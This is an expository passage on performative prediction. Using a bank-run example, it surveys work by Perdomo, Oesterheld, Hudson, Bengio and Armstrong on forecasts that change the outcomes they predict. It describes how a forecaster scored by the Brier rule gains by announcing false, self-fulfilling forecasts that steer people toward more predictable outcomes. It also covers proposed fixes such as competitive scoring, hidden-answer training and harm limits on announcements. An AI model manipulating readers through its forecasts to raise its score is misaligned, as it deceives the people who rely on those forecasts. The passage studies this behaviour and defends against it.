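Juan Perdomo, Tijana Zrnic, Celestine Mendler-Dünner and Moritz Hardt studied such cases in 2020 under the name *performative prediction*. They call a prediction *performatively stable* if it is still the best prediction for the world that results from announcing it. Suppose the true chance of a run is 0.2 + 0.5q when the forecaster announces q. If she announces 0.2, the chance becomes 0.3. If she then announces 0.3, it becomes 0.35, and further corrections bring her closer to the stable forecast of 0.4. Perdomo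 and colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges like this if people react weakly enough to the predictions and the loss is suitably curved.

But the stable forecast needn't have the best score. If t is the true chance, the expected Brier score in this example is

(q − t)² + t(1 − t) = 0.2 + 0.1q

The best announcement is therefore 0, which scores 0.20, although the true chance is then 0.2. The honest forecast of 0.4 scores worse, at 0.24. The Brier score is proper when forecasts don't affect the outcome, but here it rewards a false forecast that makes the outcome easier to predict.

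Calibration doesn't solve this problem either. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can meet a demanding calibration standard for outcomes it influences and still have the highest possible average loss. Suppose the chance of a run is 0.1 if the forecaster announces a probability below 0.5, and 0.5 otherwise. A forecaster who always announces 0.5 is perfectly calibrated, even though a lower announcement would have made the outcome more predictable.

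In 2023 Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues tried to repair the scoring. They showed that for yes-or-no events that forecasts can influence only to a limited degree, some scoring rules make the best announcement as close as we like to a stable one. They also proved that this is impossible in general for three or more outcomes.

In 2024 Rubi Hudson proposed scoring forecasters against each other. Suppose a bank's manager is choosing between a bold plan with a 0.5 chance of failure and a cautious one with a 0.05 chance. A single forecaster scored on the plan that goes ahead would prefer the cautious one, because its result is easier to predict, so she might exaggerate the danger of the bold plan. If there are two forecasters, and each is rewarded with her own score minus the other's, steering the manager towards the cautious plan raises both scores equally, so neither gains. This removes the reward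 for making the world predictable, but it doesn't determine which of two self-fulfilling forecasts they give. If both forecasters announce a 0.9 chance of a bank run, and neither could calm the depositors by dissenting alone, neither has a reason to change her forecast.

Bengio and colleagues split such cases between the predictor and the separate program. They treat an announcement as an intervention in the world, as *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) does. The predictor estimates the chance of a run after each possible announcement, and the program looks for an announcement that will be accurate once people have heard it. If there are several, it may choose the least harmful, which here is 0.1. Utilities therefore affect the choice of announcement but not the predictor's estimates.

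Sometimes no published forecast can be accurate. If a forecast below 0.5 makes the bank careless and raises the chance of a run to 0.8, while a forecast of 0.5 or higher brings in government help and lowers the chance to 0.2, every forecast will be off by at least 0.3. The program can publish the forecast with the smallest error or publish none.

Another way to keep predictions honest is to have the machine predict what would happen if nobody read its forecast. Stuart Armstrong proposed a way to train a machine to do this. The operators hide a random fraction of its answers from everyone, perhaps one in a hundred, and score only those. A hidden answer can't affect the outcome that determines its score, so the machine can't improve its score by manipulating readers. At that rate, however, 99 of every hundred forecasts provide no feedback.

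The chance of a bank run without a forecast may not be the number that readers need. If that chance is 0.3 and the machine announces it, depositors relax and the true chance falls to 0.1. If it is 0.6, announcing it raises the true chance to 0.9, so someone still has to decide whether to publish the forecast. Bengio and colleagues use silence as the baseline for this decision. When the chance without a forecast is 0.3, announcing 0.9 multiplies the odds of a run by 21, which a sensible limit on the increase would block, while announcing 0.1 lowers the odds. They note that silence is a suitable baseline only when it is the cautious choice.

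Hiding an answer also works only if depositors can't get the same answer elsewhere. If they consult a similar machine whose forecast is public, the hidden forecast will be scored on an outcome that the public one has influenced. Both machines could then predict 0.9 and be right.
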